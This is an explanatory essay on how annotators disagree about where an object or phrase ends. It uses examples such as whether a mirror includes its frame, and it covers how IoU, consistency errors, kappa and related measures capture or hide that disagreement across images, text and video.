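# Disagreement over Part-Whole Boundaries in Annotation, and What It Teaches about Specifying Concepts

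## What is a part-whole boundary in annotation?

Annotation means adding labels to data used to train or test an AI system. Often the label is an outline around an object in a photograph, and the annotator must decide what belongs to the object. Everything that counts as part of the object makes up its extent, and a part-whole boundary is the limit of that extent. People who see the same object and use the same word for it can still draw this boundary in different places. For example, they may disagree about whether a bottle includes its handle.

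Two careful people who know what a mirror is may still outline "the mirror" differently in the same photograph of a hallway. One might trace the edge of the glass, and the other the outer edge of the wooden frame. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Meta model that finds every instance of a short noun phrase in an image, gives this case as its example of "boundary ambiguity".

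A person who tells an AI system to cut the mirror out of a photograph also doesn't specify what counts as part of the mirror, even though the system may understand the word perfectly well.

### Masks, wholes and parts

Developers train a model by adjusting it until its output resembles the labels, then test it by counting differences between its output and the labels as errors. If annotators habitually leave out frames, the model learns to leave them out too, and any model that includes them scores lower in testing. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) warn in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* that incomplete or overconfident labels bias both training and testing.

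The simplest label is a name for the whole image. A bounding box adds a location with a rectangle that fits tightly around the object. A mask is more exact because it is the set of pixels that belong to the object. Dividing an image into masks is called segmentation. An annotator working by hand clicks points around the object until they close into a polygon. Barriuso and Torralba (2012) write in *Notes on image annotation* that a window takes four clicks, one for each corner.

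Models now do much of this work. For SAM 3, one model proposed noun phrases and another proposed masks for them. Verifiers then accepted or rejected each mask and checked whether the accepted masks covered every instance of the phrase. At first the verifiers were all people, but Carion and colleagues later trained language models on those people's verdicts to do some of the verification. People still made corrections by hand when instances were missing. To pass, a mask had to fit the phrase and have no holes or gaps. A verifier who sees only the glass marked as "mirror" therefore has to decide whether a mirror includes its frame before deciding whether the mask has a gap.

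Labeling parts differs from labeling only whole objects because one pixel can have several labels. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a dataset of about 25,000 images with both kinds of label. It defines an object part as a component of an object that has "some functional meaning", such as a head or a leg. Parts can have parts of their own: a rim is part of a wheel, which is part of a car, and a knob is part of a door, which may be part of a cabinet. The rim's pixels are therefore labeled as rim, wheel and car, and these labels don't conflict because each has its own place in the hierarchy of parts.

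When each object gets one mask and one name, there is no such tree, so the annotator must either include the frame or leave it out. Labelling parts postpones this choice, since the annotator can draw the glass and frame separately, but someone still has to make it when joining the parts into a whole. Whoever writes a list of parts must also choose its granularity, or how finely to divide a scene. ADE20K has separate entries for "chair arm" and "chair armrest", while *OV-PARTS* (2023), a benchmark for models that segment parts by name, merges the two.

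### Three kinds of disagreement

Two annotators can produce different masks for several reasons. Drawing more carefully removes only drawing noise, the small differences between outlines when both annotators mean to follow the same edge. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) shows examples on a fridge and a wing from LVIS, a large collection of labelled photographs. Annotators outlined each object twice, independently, and the two outlines differ by a few pixels in some places and meet in others. Zooming in and taking more time would bring them closer.

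*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) also includes a cupboard from LVIS that two annotators boxed differently. One box covers the cupboard's full height, including the drawer, and the other leaves the drawer out. This is extent disagreement, and more time would not have resolved it, because each box fits well around what its annotator took the cupboard to be. In the same kitchen, one annotator split a run of cupboards at the doors while the other drew a single box around them, again disagreeing about what belongs to one cupboard.

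The picture also contains a window that one annotator labelled as a cupboard. This dispute is about whether the word applies at all. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst attribute it to poor image quality, but not every such dispute involves a mistake. When the ADE20K annotator relabelled the same images after six months, the new label was sometimes "truck" where the earlier one was "car". Carion and colleagues report that when a phrase is vague, even trained annotators can disagree on whether the thing is in the picture.

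Asking both annotators what a spot is and whether it is part of the mirror separates the cases fairly well. In a part-whole disagreement, both will say that a spot on the wooden surround is the frame, but they will disagree about whether it is part of the mirror. With drawing noise, they would agree on both answers for any spot they looked at closely. If the meaning of "mirror" is in doubt, they will disagree even about the middle of the object. Some cases fall between these categories, such as a wardrobe door with a mirrored front, which could count as a mirror with a lot of door attached or as no mirror at all.

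The usual ways of sorting annotation differences have no separate category for differences in extent. Zhou and colleagues sort theirs into outline quality, choice of name and missing objects. Penquitt and colleagues use missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes, and Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst use a similar list but add merged and split objects. In each scheme, an outline that leaves out a drawer or frame would most naturally be counted as badly drawn, even though the difference didn't come from poor drawing.

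Datasets can also omit disagreement over an object's extent, even when their makers set out to record disagreement. Penquitt and colleagues re-labelled four well-known image collections in steps. Annotators first marked every candidate object with a point, then two of them worked on a box for each point, and finally at least eleven people chose a class for the box or said they could not tell. The published label keeps the spread of those votes, so a user can see that, say, eight in eleven people called something a truck. But it keeps only one box, so the user can't see how far people differed over the object's extent.

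### Guideline and convention

Annotators usually get a guideline, meaning written instructions, as well as the word itself. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst distinguish the guideline from the convention, which is the reading of the guideline that annotators actually adopt. They add that in the best case the guideline is unambiguous and the two coincide.

A guideline can define a mirror's boundary exactly when the project has a specific use for the annotations. In *Mirror3D*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2021) wanted to correct errors from depth cameras, which return wrong distances or none at all from reflective surfaces. Their precise masks cover only the visible mirror surface. They have to exclude the frame because the method estimates the mirror's distance using a strip of pixels just outside the mask, where the material is often not reflective and the readings are better. Someone who wanted to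 erase the mirror from a photograph would need a mask that includes the frame.

When no instruction covers a case, annotators make up a rule and keep to it. Adela Barriuso, a shop owner with no training in computer vision, labelled more than 250,000 objects. Her notes, which Barriuso and Torralba published, list the rules she settled on. She labelled what she could see through an open door, but nothing behind a closed window or inside a glass-fronted cabinet. She labelled a cake under a transparent cover as "container". If a curtain hid a window completely, she labelled only the curtain. She never labelled objects reflected in a mirror. She was unsure about her rules for glass doors and closed windows, but wrote that "in many cases one has to adopt some criteria".

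Her labels are consistent, and a model could learn her rules from them even if no one had written those rules into a guideline. Another project may need the opposite rules. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a test of whether AI models can tell real objects from reflections, required annotators to outline the reflected objects as well as the real ones. Someone who combined the two sets of labels would find reflected furniture outlined in only one of them, though no annotator had made a mistake. The effect is harder to see within a single dataset. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst point out that if most annotators read an ambiguous guideline the same way, a model may learn that reading and score better than the disagreement among annotators would seem to allow.

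### Intersection over union

The standard measure of agreement between two masks is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Identical masks score 1, and masks that do not overlap score 0.

Suppose the glass of the hallway mirror measures 40 by 60 cm, an area of 2,400 square centimetres. With a frame 5 cm wide on every side, the whole mirror measures 50 by 70 cm, or 3,500 square centimetres. The glass lies entirely inside the framed mirror, so the shared area is 2,400, the combined area is 3,500, and the IoU is 0.69. Now suppose a third person tries to trace the edge of the glass but draws the line half a centimetre too far inside it all the way round. That mask measures 39 by 59 cm, or 2,301 square centimetres, and its IoU with the true glass is 0.96. This person would have to draw the line about 4 cm inside the edge on every side for carelessness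 alone to lower the IoU as much as the disagreement over the frame does.

Benchmarks count two masks as a match if their IoU is at or above a set threshold, and otherwise count the prediction as an error. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists 0.5 as the criterion of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, and 0.75 as the "strict" criterion of its successor COCO.

| Masks compared | Shared area (cm²) | Combined area (cm²) | IoU | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
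|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, and glass with frame | 2,400 | 3,500 | 0.69 | match | error |
| Glass, and outline 0.5 cm inside it | 2,301 | 2,400 | 0.96 | match | match |

So whether the two people in the hallway agree about the mirror depends on a threshold that somebody chose for other reasons. Many benchmarks instead average over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Carion and colleagues do this when they score how well a model has placed its masks. In an image with one mirror, if the label covers only the glass, a model that includes the frame passes the four lowest thresholds and scores 0.4, while the model with the half-centimetre slip passes all ten.

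A low IoU does not always indicate a disagreement about extent, nor a high one drawing noise, because IoU depends on the object's size in the picture. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the two outlines of the fridge have an IoU of 0.97 and those of the wing only 0.81, although the lines stray by similar distances. An object's area grows with the square of its size, while the length of its outline grows only in proportion, so the same drawing error lowers the IoU of a larger object less. In a photograph of the hallway mirror taken from ten times as far away, a slip of the same number of pixels corresponds to 5 cm on the glass, and the IoU drops to 0.63. That is lower than the IoU for the frame disagreement, which stays at 0.69 from any distance.

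Boundary IoU, which Cheng and colleagues propose instead, separates the two cases better when the mirror is close. It compares only a narrow strip just inside each outline. In their analysis, the strip's width is 2% of the picture's diagonal, or 2 cm if the photograph covers an area of 60 by 80 cm around the mirror. The half-centimetre slip then scores 0.60. The glass and the framed mirror score 0, because the two people accurately followed different edges and the strips inside those edges don't overlap.

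Ordinary IoU is still used to check annotators' work. For *When Depth Lies*, a second annotator redrew a random fifth of each batch of 100 images without seeing the first outlines. If the mean IoU fell below 0.85, a third annotator redid the whole batch from scratch. The annotators were told to outline the reflective surface, which leaves little doubt about whether to include the frame. If they had been told only to outline the "mirror", the check would have missed many disagreements over the frame. In a sample of twenty mirrors like the one in the hallway, the mean IoU would still be 0.86 if seven pairs of outlines differed over the frame and the other thirteen were half a centimetre apart.

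## How much do annotators disagree about where an object ends?

Researchers who asked several people to outline the same objects have reported results ranging from high consistency to an even split. Much of that range arises because they asked different questions and counted different things. Most of their figures combine disagreement about where an object ends with disagreement about which objects are in the picture, how many there are and what to call them, so a reader has to work out how much of each figure is the first kind.

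### Dividing a picture freely

Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, asked ten people to divide photographs of natural scenes into segments, and collected 150 segmentations of 50 images. The first annotators were students in a graduate computer vision class, who had to work as if they knew nothing about the field. The instructions were deliberately vague so that people would break up each scene in whatever way came naturally. Each segment had to represent a distinct thing, and all the segments had to be about equally important. The researchers told annotators that "the number of things in each image is up to you", but suggested a range of 2 to 20.

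The number of segments in a single image varied between annotators by as much as a factor of ten, but Martin and colleagues describe the segmentations as highly consistent. They suppose that a person sees a scene as a tree of parts, in which a bottle, for instance, divides into a body and a handle. Two people may see the same tree but segment it at different levels, one marking the whole bottle and the other marking its body and handle separately. The researchers didn't want to count that as disagreement, so they designed two error measures that ignore it.

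Both measures start from a single pixel p. Let R(S, p) be the segment that contains p in segmentation S. The local refinement error is the share of the pixel's segment in S₁ that lies outside its segment in S₂:

E(S₁, S₂, p) = |R(S₁, p) ∖ R(S₂, p)| / |R(S₁, p)|

The bars count pixels, and the sign ∖ removes from the first segment everything that also lies in the second. The error is 0 when the first segment lies wholly inside the second, as a handle lies inside a bottle. In the opposite direction it is above 0, because most of the bottle lies outside the handle. For an image of n pixels, the two measures combine these directions differently:

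GCE(S₁, S₂) = (1/n) · min{ Σ E(S₁, S₂, pᵢ), Σ E(S₂, S₁, pᵢ) }

LCE(S₁, S₂) = (1/n) · Σ min{ E(S₁, S₂, pᵢ), E(S₂, S₁, pᵢ) }

Global consistency error (GCE) adds up the errors over the whole image in each direction and keeps the smaller total. It is 0 only if one person divided every region at least as finely as the other. Local consistency error (LCE) keeps the smaller error at each pixel, so it is also 0 when one person split the bottle and the other split the background. LCE is never larger than GCE.

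Suppose a 1,000-pixel image shows a bottle with a 90-pixel body and a 10-pixel handle. The first annotator marks the whole bottle as one segment and the other 900 pixels as another. The second annotator divides the bottle into separate segments for the body and handle. Each of the second annotator's segments lies inside one of the first annotator's, so both errors are 0.

Now suppose that the second annotator leaves the handle in the background, which then has 910 pixels. Measured from the first annotator's segments, the error is 10/100 at each body pixel, 90/100 at each handle pixel and 0 at each background pixel, for a total of 18. In the opposite direction, the error is 0 at each body pixel, 900/910 at each handle pixel and 10/910 at each background pixel, for a total of about 19.8. GCE divides the smaller total by the image's 1,000 pixels, which gives 0.018. LCE uses the smaller error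 at each pixel, so only the handle pixels contribute, at 0.9 each, which gives 0.009.

| What the annotators did | GCE | LCE | IoU of the two bottle segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second gave the handle its own segment | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second left the handle in the background | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| Second gave the handle its own segment, first split the background in half | 0.018 | 0 | 0.90 |

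In the database, GCE averaged 0.11 for two segmentations of the same image and 0.39 for segmentations of different images. The LCE averages were 0.07 and 0.30. A GCE cut-off of 0.16 misclassified only 5.9% of the pairs. These averages show that people don't divide scenes at random, but they are a poor measure of how much people disagree about where an object ends. Leaving the handle in the background gives a GCE of only 0.018, about a sixth of the same-image average, because the measure averages the error over every pixel in the image. Disagreement about extent has a large effect on GCE only when the disputed part fills much of the image. In the close-up of the hallway mirror, which covers 60 by 80 cm, counting the frame as wall gives a GCE of 0.25, but giving the frame its own segment gives 0.

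The measures also understate disagreement when one person makes far fewer segments than the other. A single segment covering the whole image has an error of 0 when compared with any other segmentation. Martin and colleagues warn that comparisons mean little unless the numbers of segments are roughly equal, but their own annotators often made quite different numbers of segments.

The annotators in this experiment didn't have to outline "the bottle" either. They didn't name their segments, so they never had to decide whether the word covered the handle. The tenfold range measures granularity, and the low errors mean that one person's segments mostly fit inside another's. Both results could hold even if only half the annotators would have included the handle.

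### Asking about the handle

In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators*, Benenson, Popov and Ferrari (2019) tested 30 novices on common but awkward cases, such as a bottle with a handle and a box truck with a visible load. They ran the test before collecting masks for 2.5 million objects in Open Images, a large public collection of photographs. They first checked that the novices understood the task, but gave them no detailed policy on what to include. The novices split close to 50/50 on whether the handle was part of the bottle, and on whether the load was part of the truck.

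A group disagrees most on a yes-or-no question when it is evenly split. Two people picked at random will then give different answers about half the time. If 80% of the group had included the handle, two people would differ only 32% of the time.

Benenson and colleagues call this evidence "anecdotal", which is fair. With 30 people, an even split is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to two thirds. A bigger limitation is that the researchers picked objects they already thought were hard to judge, so the result doesn't show how many objects in an ordinary photograph have a part like the handle. Still, the disagreement is hard to blame on carelessness or on not knowing the word, since the novices understood the task and the objects were familiar.

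In the same project, annotators painted 5,000 objects twice, this time with written policies, and the two masks of each object had a mean IoU of 0.90. Earlier work had reported about 0.80 for COCO, whose annotators drew polygons. The policies may have helped, but so may other differences. The painters had a better tool for curves, spent more than two minutes on the average object, and worked only on fairly large objects.

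As with the hallway mirrors, annotators can have a high mean score and still disagree about where an object ends. If the handle makes up a tenth of the bottle and one annotator leaves it out, the pair will still score 0.90.

### A ceiling on test scores

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst estimated how high any model could score when the test labels contradict one another, a limit they call "label convergence". They used 5,000 images from LVIS that pairs of annotators had labelled independently under the same guideline. They treated one annotator's boxes as a model's predictions and scored them against the other's, swapping the roles at random.

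Their score was mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for models that find objects. For each category, it combines the share of predicted boxes that match a labelled object with the share of labelled objects that have a matching prediction. It then averages the results over all categories and the usual ten IoU thresholds. A perfect score is 100.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst repeated the calculation on 1,000 random samples of 500 images. Their 95% interval ran from 62.64 to 67.52 for boxes and from 57.32 to 62.24 for masks. An annotator scored as if they were a model would therefore fall about 35 points short of a perfect score on boxes and 40 on masks, simply because the two annotators disagree. Co-DETR, a leading detector in 2024, scored 66.8 on boxes and 60.2 on masks. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that models were already capable enough for the task and that the labels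 were now limiting the scores.

A detector may be able to score above this ceiling. The interval is wide because the samples are small. For all 5,000 images together it would be roughly a third as wide, and Co-DETR's box score would then probably lie above it. A model could beat the human score by hedging, as well as by picking up the majority's convention. All the human boxes had the same confidence score, 0.99, whereas a detector can output one box for the cupboard with its drawer and another without, rank them, and usually lose little for the one that doesn't match.

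The ceiling also varies widely between collections. For TexBiG, a set of 2,257 images of document layouts, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst estimated a ceiling of 80 to 84 for boxes. They also compared the original COCO and Open Images labels with labels another team made later. The average scores were 28 for COCO and 21 for Open Images, but the researchers set these aside, partly because the two sets of annotators had followed different guidelines.

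To explain the lost points, they sorted the differences into five types: badly drawn boundaries, wrong classes, missed objects, additional objects, and objects that one annotator merged and the other kept separate. Missed objects and wrong classes were the most common. Taken at face value, this makes extent a minor source of disagreement.

Their sorting procedure doesn't identify disagreements about extent, though. It first pairs boxes of the same class whose IoU reaches the threshold, then tries merging boxes within a class, and then tries pairing boxes across classes. Any box left over counts as missed or additional. One annotator boxed the cupboard with its drawer and the other without. If the drawer takes up a fifth of the larger box's height, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.8. At any threshold up to 0.8 they count as a correct match, so the disagreement isn't counted. At 0.85 they no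 longer match, and unless another box happens to fit, the cupboard counts as missed even though both annotators drew it.

The results support this. Both common types increase markedly as the threshold rises, but the threshold is chosen after annotation, so it can't affect how many objects annotators overlooked. Some of the "missed" objects must therefore be ones that both annotators boxed, but differently. We can't tell from the tally how many of these differences are about the object's extent and how many are just carelessness. Even for the cupboard, where the picture is available, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst are unsure whether to blame an ambiguous guideline or the annotator's skill.

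### Three annotators and one phrase

The test set for SAM 3 is closer to the hallway problem because its annotators started from a phrase. Carion and colleagues had three people independently mark every instance for each image and phrase, from scratch and without seeing the model's masks. They then measured agreement among the three in two ways. The random-pair protocol picks two of the three annotators at random for each image and phrase, scores one against the other, and takes the median of a thousand repetitions. The oracle protocol picks the pair that agrees best. Random pairs scored 55.5, and the best pairs scored 76.2.

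Each score is the product of two others. The first measures how well the annotators' masks match. At a given IoU threshold it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of matched masks and FP and FN are the numbers of unmatched masks from each annotator. Carion and colleagues average this over the ten usual thresholds. The second measures how well the annotators agree on whether the object is in the picture. It is a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

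| Protocol | Mask agreement | Presence agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three pairs | 77.0 | 0.99 | 76.2 |
| Random pair | 63.4 | 0.87 | 55.5 |

Several things besides ambiguity about extent widen the 21-point gap. Presence alone accounts for seven to nine of the points, depending on which of the two factors one changes first. It also affects the mask score, because if one annotator draws three masks and the other draws none, all three can count as misses.

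Annotators also disagree about how many objects there are. Carion and colleagues show examples involving houses, broccoli pieces and swimfins, as well as one in which annotators disagreed about whether a vehicle was a Jeep. Disagreements over number can lower the score more than disagreements over extent. If one person outlines a heap of broccoli as a single object and another outlines four pieces, there may be no matching masks, which gives a score of 0, compared with 0.4 for the dispute over the mirror's frame.

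Choosing the best of three pairs raises the score even when all three annotators mean the same thing. Suppose pairs of annotators score anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 by luck. A random pair averages 0.70, but the best of three independent scores averages 0.75.

Still, some of the gap comes from disagreement about extent, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. Among any three people, at least two must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question like this, so the best pair can always be two people who agree. If opinion is evenly split, random pairs will disagree half the time. The presence agreement of 0.99 has the same explanation, because whether the object is there is also a yes-or-no question.

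Agreement probably looks better than it is because annotators could mark a phrase as ambiguous when they were unsure, which may have removed some of the hardest cases before anyone compared the masks. Given the disagreement that remains, Carion and colleagues warn that a prediction that differs from the label isn't necessarily wrong, so they compare the model with all three annotators and keep the best result. The human score they compare with SAM 3's also uses the best pair, so it is an upper estimate of how well two people agree.

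### Borders inside an object

Labelling parts separately postpones the decision about the handle, but it shifts some of the disagreement to the borders between parts. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 24,000 images in which annotators marked parts from a fixed list. For four-legged animals, the list has head, body, foot and tail. A rule assigns horns to the head, but no such rule settles where the head stops and the body begins. A dog has no visible edge there. *PartImageNet* reports that it is "impossible to make clear annotation rules" that would keep everyone consistent about such borders.

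Two annotators can agree exactly on a dog's outline and still disagree about where its head ends. Suppose the dog covers 5,000 pixels. One annotator labels 1,000 of them as head, and the other draws the line lower on the neck and labels 1,300. Their annotations then have an IoU of 1 for the whole dog, 0.93 for the body, and 0.77 for the head.

The list contains a foot but no leg, so someone has to decide how much of the leg belongs to the foot and how much to the body. For bottles, it contains only a body and a mouth, so the handle has no label of its own.

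He and colleagues dealt with this mainly by organising the work. They gave each group of annotators one broad kind of object and let its members talk freely. Inspectors taught the rules beforehand and checked random samples, and the people who had written the rules reviewed most of the images at the end. These are sensible precautions, but He and colleagues give no figure for annotator agreement in their discussion of consistency. The arrangement would also hide some differences. If the reptile group ended the head in a different place from the mammal group, each group would look consistent, and no image would have labels from both.

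### Two studies from 2026

In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) had many more people outline the same few pictures. The pictures showed five underwater scenes at three levels of cloudiness each, with objects such as rocks, mugs and rubbish. Each of the 104 volunteers worked on three images. As in the 2001 experiment, the instructions left room for interpretation. The researchers didn't describe the scenes or the objects to look for, because they wanted to avoid influencing people.

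Their study included clear images, where poor visibility can't explain the disagreement. The 79 volunteers who outlined these images disagreed about which things were worth marking. Twelve marked the LEGO baseboard on which the objects stood, and three of the 12 also marked the rim of the tub. Four others marked the small screws that held the baseboard down. One person outlined only the largest rock, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures.

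Other differences concerned extent. Some volunteers included the hole in a mug's handle as part of the mug, and others left it out. Many drew no separate outline for a shell or crab stuck to the middle of a rock, so it became part of the rock. A few drew one line around several neighbouring rocks.

Cloudy water added mistakes that look much the same in the data. At the middle level of cloudiness, some people outlined bright patches of one rock as if they were separate objects, a mistake Humblot-Renaux and colleagues never saw in the clear images. A mask that covers part of a rock may therefore come from someone who couldn't see the rest of it. The researchers say the causes are difficult to separate without explanations from the annotators.

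Their figures suggest that annotators had more trouble deciding what to outline than outlining it. Excluding objects that an annotator had skipped, the median IoU with the reference masks was 0.915. The typical outline was therefore close to the reference, although the median doesn't show how many outlines were missing a part. Agreement was highest among the five people who knew the dataset very well and among people who had outlined objects for datasets before. We would expect this if some agreement comes from learning a shared convention, but the groups were small and may have differed in other ways.

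The volunteers also rated their confidence in each outline. In clear and moderately cloudy water, these ratings were only weakly related to how well the outline fitted the reference (a rank correlation of 0.26), and in the cloudiest water they were not related at all. Asking annotators how sure they are probably wouldn't identify disputes over extent either, since someone who thinks the hole belongs to the mug may be entirely confident about it.

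Combining many people's outlines worked better. In the clear images, the combined masks recovered every object with precise edges. But when annotators split evenly over whether to include a part, as they did with the bottle's handle, a small change in the cut-off will decide whether the part stays in the combined mask.

Penquitt and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, relabelling COCO's 5,000 validation images with boxes instead of masks. They compared their labels with the original 36,781 and sorted the differences into three kinds. They counted these differences once for all objects and once for only those objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly certain.

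| Difference from the original labels | All objects | Larger objects with surer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Object missing from the original | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) |
| Box misaligned | 7,736 (21.0%) | 3,497 (9.5%) |
| Wrong class | 254 (0.7%) | 98 (0.3%) |

Penquitt and colleagues stress missing objects, which are clearly the most common difference across the whole collection. Among the larger objects, though, misaligned boxes are the most common. This matters for extent, because annotators are less likely to overlook a large object and more likely to have to decide what belongs to it.

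The 9.5% figure doesn't measure how often annotators disagree about extent. It includes boxes that are just badly drawn, and it misses disputes that don't change the box, such as whether a mug's mask should include the hole in its handle. Some objects count as "missing" only because COCO's annotators could label a crowd of similar things as one group, while the new annotators had to label each thing separately. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and the number of books from 1,161 to 3,218. The team found no explicit labelling policy for COCO and wrote its own after studying the original labels, so some of the other differences may also come from different rules.

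Two annotators worked on each new box, but the second saw the first one's box and could accept or correct it, so their opinions were not independent.

### What nobody has counted separately

None of these studies measures how often annotators disagree about what belongs to an object in an ordinary photograph once they agree on what it is, such as a mirror or a bottle. The 30 novices judged what belongs to an object, but only in cases chosen for their difficulty. The larger studies sampled many more objects but counted disagreements over extent together with bad drawing, missed objects or differences in number.

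Researchers could measure this with existing techniques. They could take images in which the parts already have their own masks, ask several people to outline the whole object independently, and calculate how much of each part every outline covers. If one person's outline of a bottle covers 2% of the handle and another's covers 97%, they disagree about whether the handle is part of the bottle, whereas 94% and 97% would mean they drew the same thing with slightly different care. SAM 3's test set already has three independent outlines for each phrase, but it would still need masks for the parts. The main obstacle is probably cost. Penquitt and colleagues bought 5,000 hours of annotation work and say they could not afford several independent boxes for each object.

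## Does the same disagreement appear in text, video and medical scans?

An annotator who has decided what belongs to the mirror in a photograph still has to trace its edge, so differences between masks can reflect both disagreement about extent and drawing noise. Text has little drawing noise because words are separate. Two people who mean to mark the same phrase will nearly always mark the same characters, apart from a stray comma or space. In video, the equivalent noise is error in timing. Medical scans are difficult for a different reason, because the edge may not be visible in the image at all.

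### Where a phrase ends

Named-entity annotation means marking names and terms in a text, such as those for people, places or diseases. Coreference annotation means marking phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "the old bottle" and a later "it". In both, annotators must decide how many of the surrounding words to include. Given "the old bottle with the cracked handle", one annotator might mark all seven words and another only the first three.

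Exact-span scoring counts a match only if both annotators' spans start and end at the same words. Overlap scoring gives partial credit, for instance by calculating IoU over words instead of pixels. Head scoring compares only the head, the word that determines what kind of thing the phrase refers to (here, "bottle").

| One annotator marks | The other marks | Exact span | Word IoU | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
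| the old bottle | the old bottle with the cracked handle | no match | 0.43 | match |
| diabetes | type 2 diabetes | no match | 0.33 | match |
| lung cancer | lung cancer patients | no match | 0.67 | no match |

Head scoring suits coreference because the goal is to identify which phrases refer to the same thing. Both annotators marked the same bottle, whether or not they included the words about its handle. Exact-span scoring would treat them as if they had marked unrelated phrases. Overlap scoring gives them less credit than it gives the pair in the last row, where one annotator marked a disease and the other marked a group of people.

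Head scoring also accepts "diabetes" for "type 2 diabetes", which is a drawback for anyone compiling a list of diagnoses, because they need to keep the type. A project that scores only heads treats the rest of the phrase as irrelevant to its purpose. Its annotators may disagree about extent as much as before, but the score no longer shows that disagreement.

### Two annotators, 200 texts

*H+ Embedding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search model that divides text into phrases. To check its divisions, the researchers had two people mark the boundaries between "semantic units" in 200 English and Chinese texts. One marked an average of 16.0 boundaries per text and the other 4.6. Their F1 was 0.230 for exact spans and 0.436 for boundaries alone. The boundary F1 is twice the number of shared boundaries divided by the sum of the two annotators' counts.

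Their mean kappa was 0.166. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each made the same number of marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a text has 20 gaps between words. One annotator marks a boundary in 16 of them, and the other marks 5 of those 16. They agree on the 5 gaps they both mark and the 4 that neither marks, so pₒ is 9/20, or 0.45. By chance, both would mark a gap 0.8 × 0.25 of the time and neither would mark it 0.2 × 0.75 of the time, so pₑ is 0.35. Kappa is then 0.10/0.65, or about 0.15. That is close to the figure in the study, even though these annotators differ only in how finely they divide the text.

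The real annotators probably differed in much the same way. If every text had 16.0 boundaries from one annotator and 4.6 from the other, the highest possible F1 would be 0.447, and theirs was 0.436. This comparison is rough because the counts varied between texts, but the model's scores also suggest this pattern. The model scored 0.899 against the finer annotator alone and 0.900 against a reference that kept every boundary either person had marked. If the coarser annotator had marked many boundaries that the finer one had not, adding them would probably have changed the score more.

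Granularity and extent are hard to separate here, because every word has to go into some unit. An annotator who puts a boundary after "severe" in "severe chronic kidney disease" makes a finer division and also leaves "severe" out of the term. Zhang and colleagues raised 172 flags in their error analysis, including 56 for modifiers detached from their phrases and 52 for separated numbers.

A model that copied the finer annotator perfectly would score only 0.436 against the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on whose boundaries serve as the reference. Matching the human reference also didn't predict better search results, as the correlation between the two was 0.007 across 168 queries. With only two annotators, the study can't show how much people usually disagree, but it does show that two people can disagree very widely even when difficulty in tracing plays no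 part.

### Where an event ends

In *Generic Event Boundary Detection*, Shou, Lei and colleagues (2021) asked people to mark where a video naturally divides into shorter events, without giving them a list of event types. They used clips of about ten seconds from Kinetics, a collection of videos of human activities, and assigned five annotators to each clip.

One example from Shou and colleagues is a long jump. An annotator could mark only its start and end, separate the running, jumping and landing, or mark every footstep. They consider all of these legitimate but wanted a consistent level of detail, so they told annotators to go "1 level deeper" than the event shown by the whole clip. For the long jump, that means running, jumping and landing. They illustrated this level with examples but did not define it precisely.

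During training, reviewers checked the level of detail and the timing separately. Marking every footstep and marking only the jump as a whole were both serious errors. A boundary 0.3 to 0.6 seconds from the reference was a minor error, and one further away was serious.

Annotators still differed on some clips. When a clip showed two long jumps, some marked the boundary between the jumps, while others marked where running changed to jumping. Shou and colleagues accepted both versions, and found that a clip usually had no more than two or three. They kept every annotator's boundaries and scored a model against whichever set it matched best, much as Carion and colleagues later did with masks.

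To measure consistency, they compared each pair of annotators for a clip. They counted two boundaries as the same if the gap between them was at most 0.2 seconds, repeated this for tolerances up to 1 second, and averaged the F1 scores. Most clips scored above 0.5, which they describe as a decent degree of consensus. However, the clips are short and the boundaries frequent, so some agreement is expected by chance. Two people who each placed five boundaries at random in ten seconds would score about 0.35.

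A later project, *GEB+* (2022), had people mark boundaries in Kinetics clips again. Compared with the earlier annotations, nearly 90% of the new ones had an F1 above 0.5, and nearly 70% had an F1 above 0.7. So the original results weren't peculiar to one group of annotators, although two sets of boundaries can differ a lot and still have an F1 of 0.5.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, measured how much the original annotators agreed beyond chance. They cut each clip into 20 equal intervals and recorded whether each annotator had put a boundary in each interval. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two people, was only 0.294. Some of the disagreement is timing noise. The intervals are about half a second long, so if two people mark the same moment a tenth of a second apart, their marks can fall into different intervals.

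Kang and colleagues also ran an exercise without the timing problem, in which ten people only had to accept or reject each of 100 proposed boundaries in first-person video. Kappa was still only 0.345. All ten agreed on 23 of the boundaries, and they split five to five on 13. The sample contained more doubtful cases than usual, because half were boundaries that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had rejected, and the model rejected only 17% of proposals overall. But since nobody had to place a boundary, the disagreement must have been about whether one event had ended and another begun.

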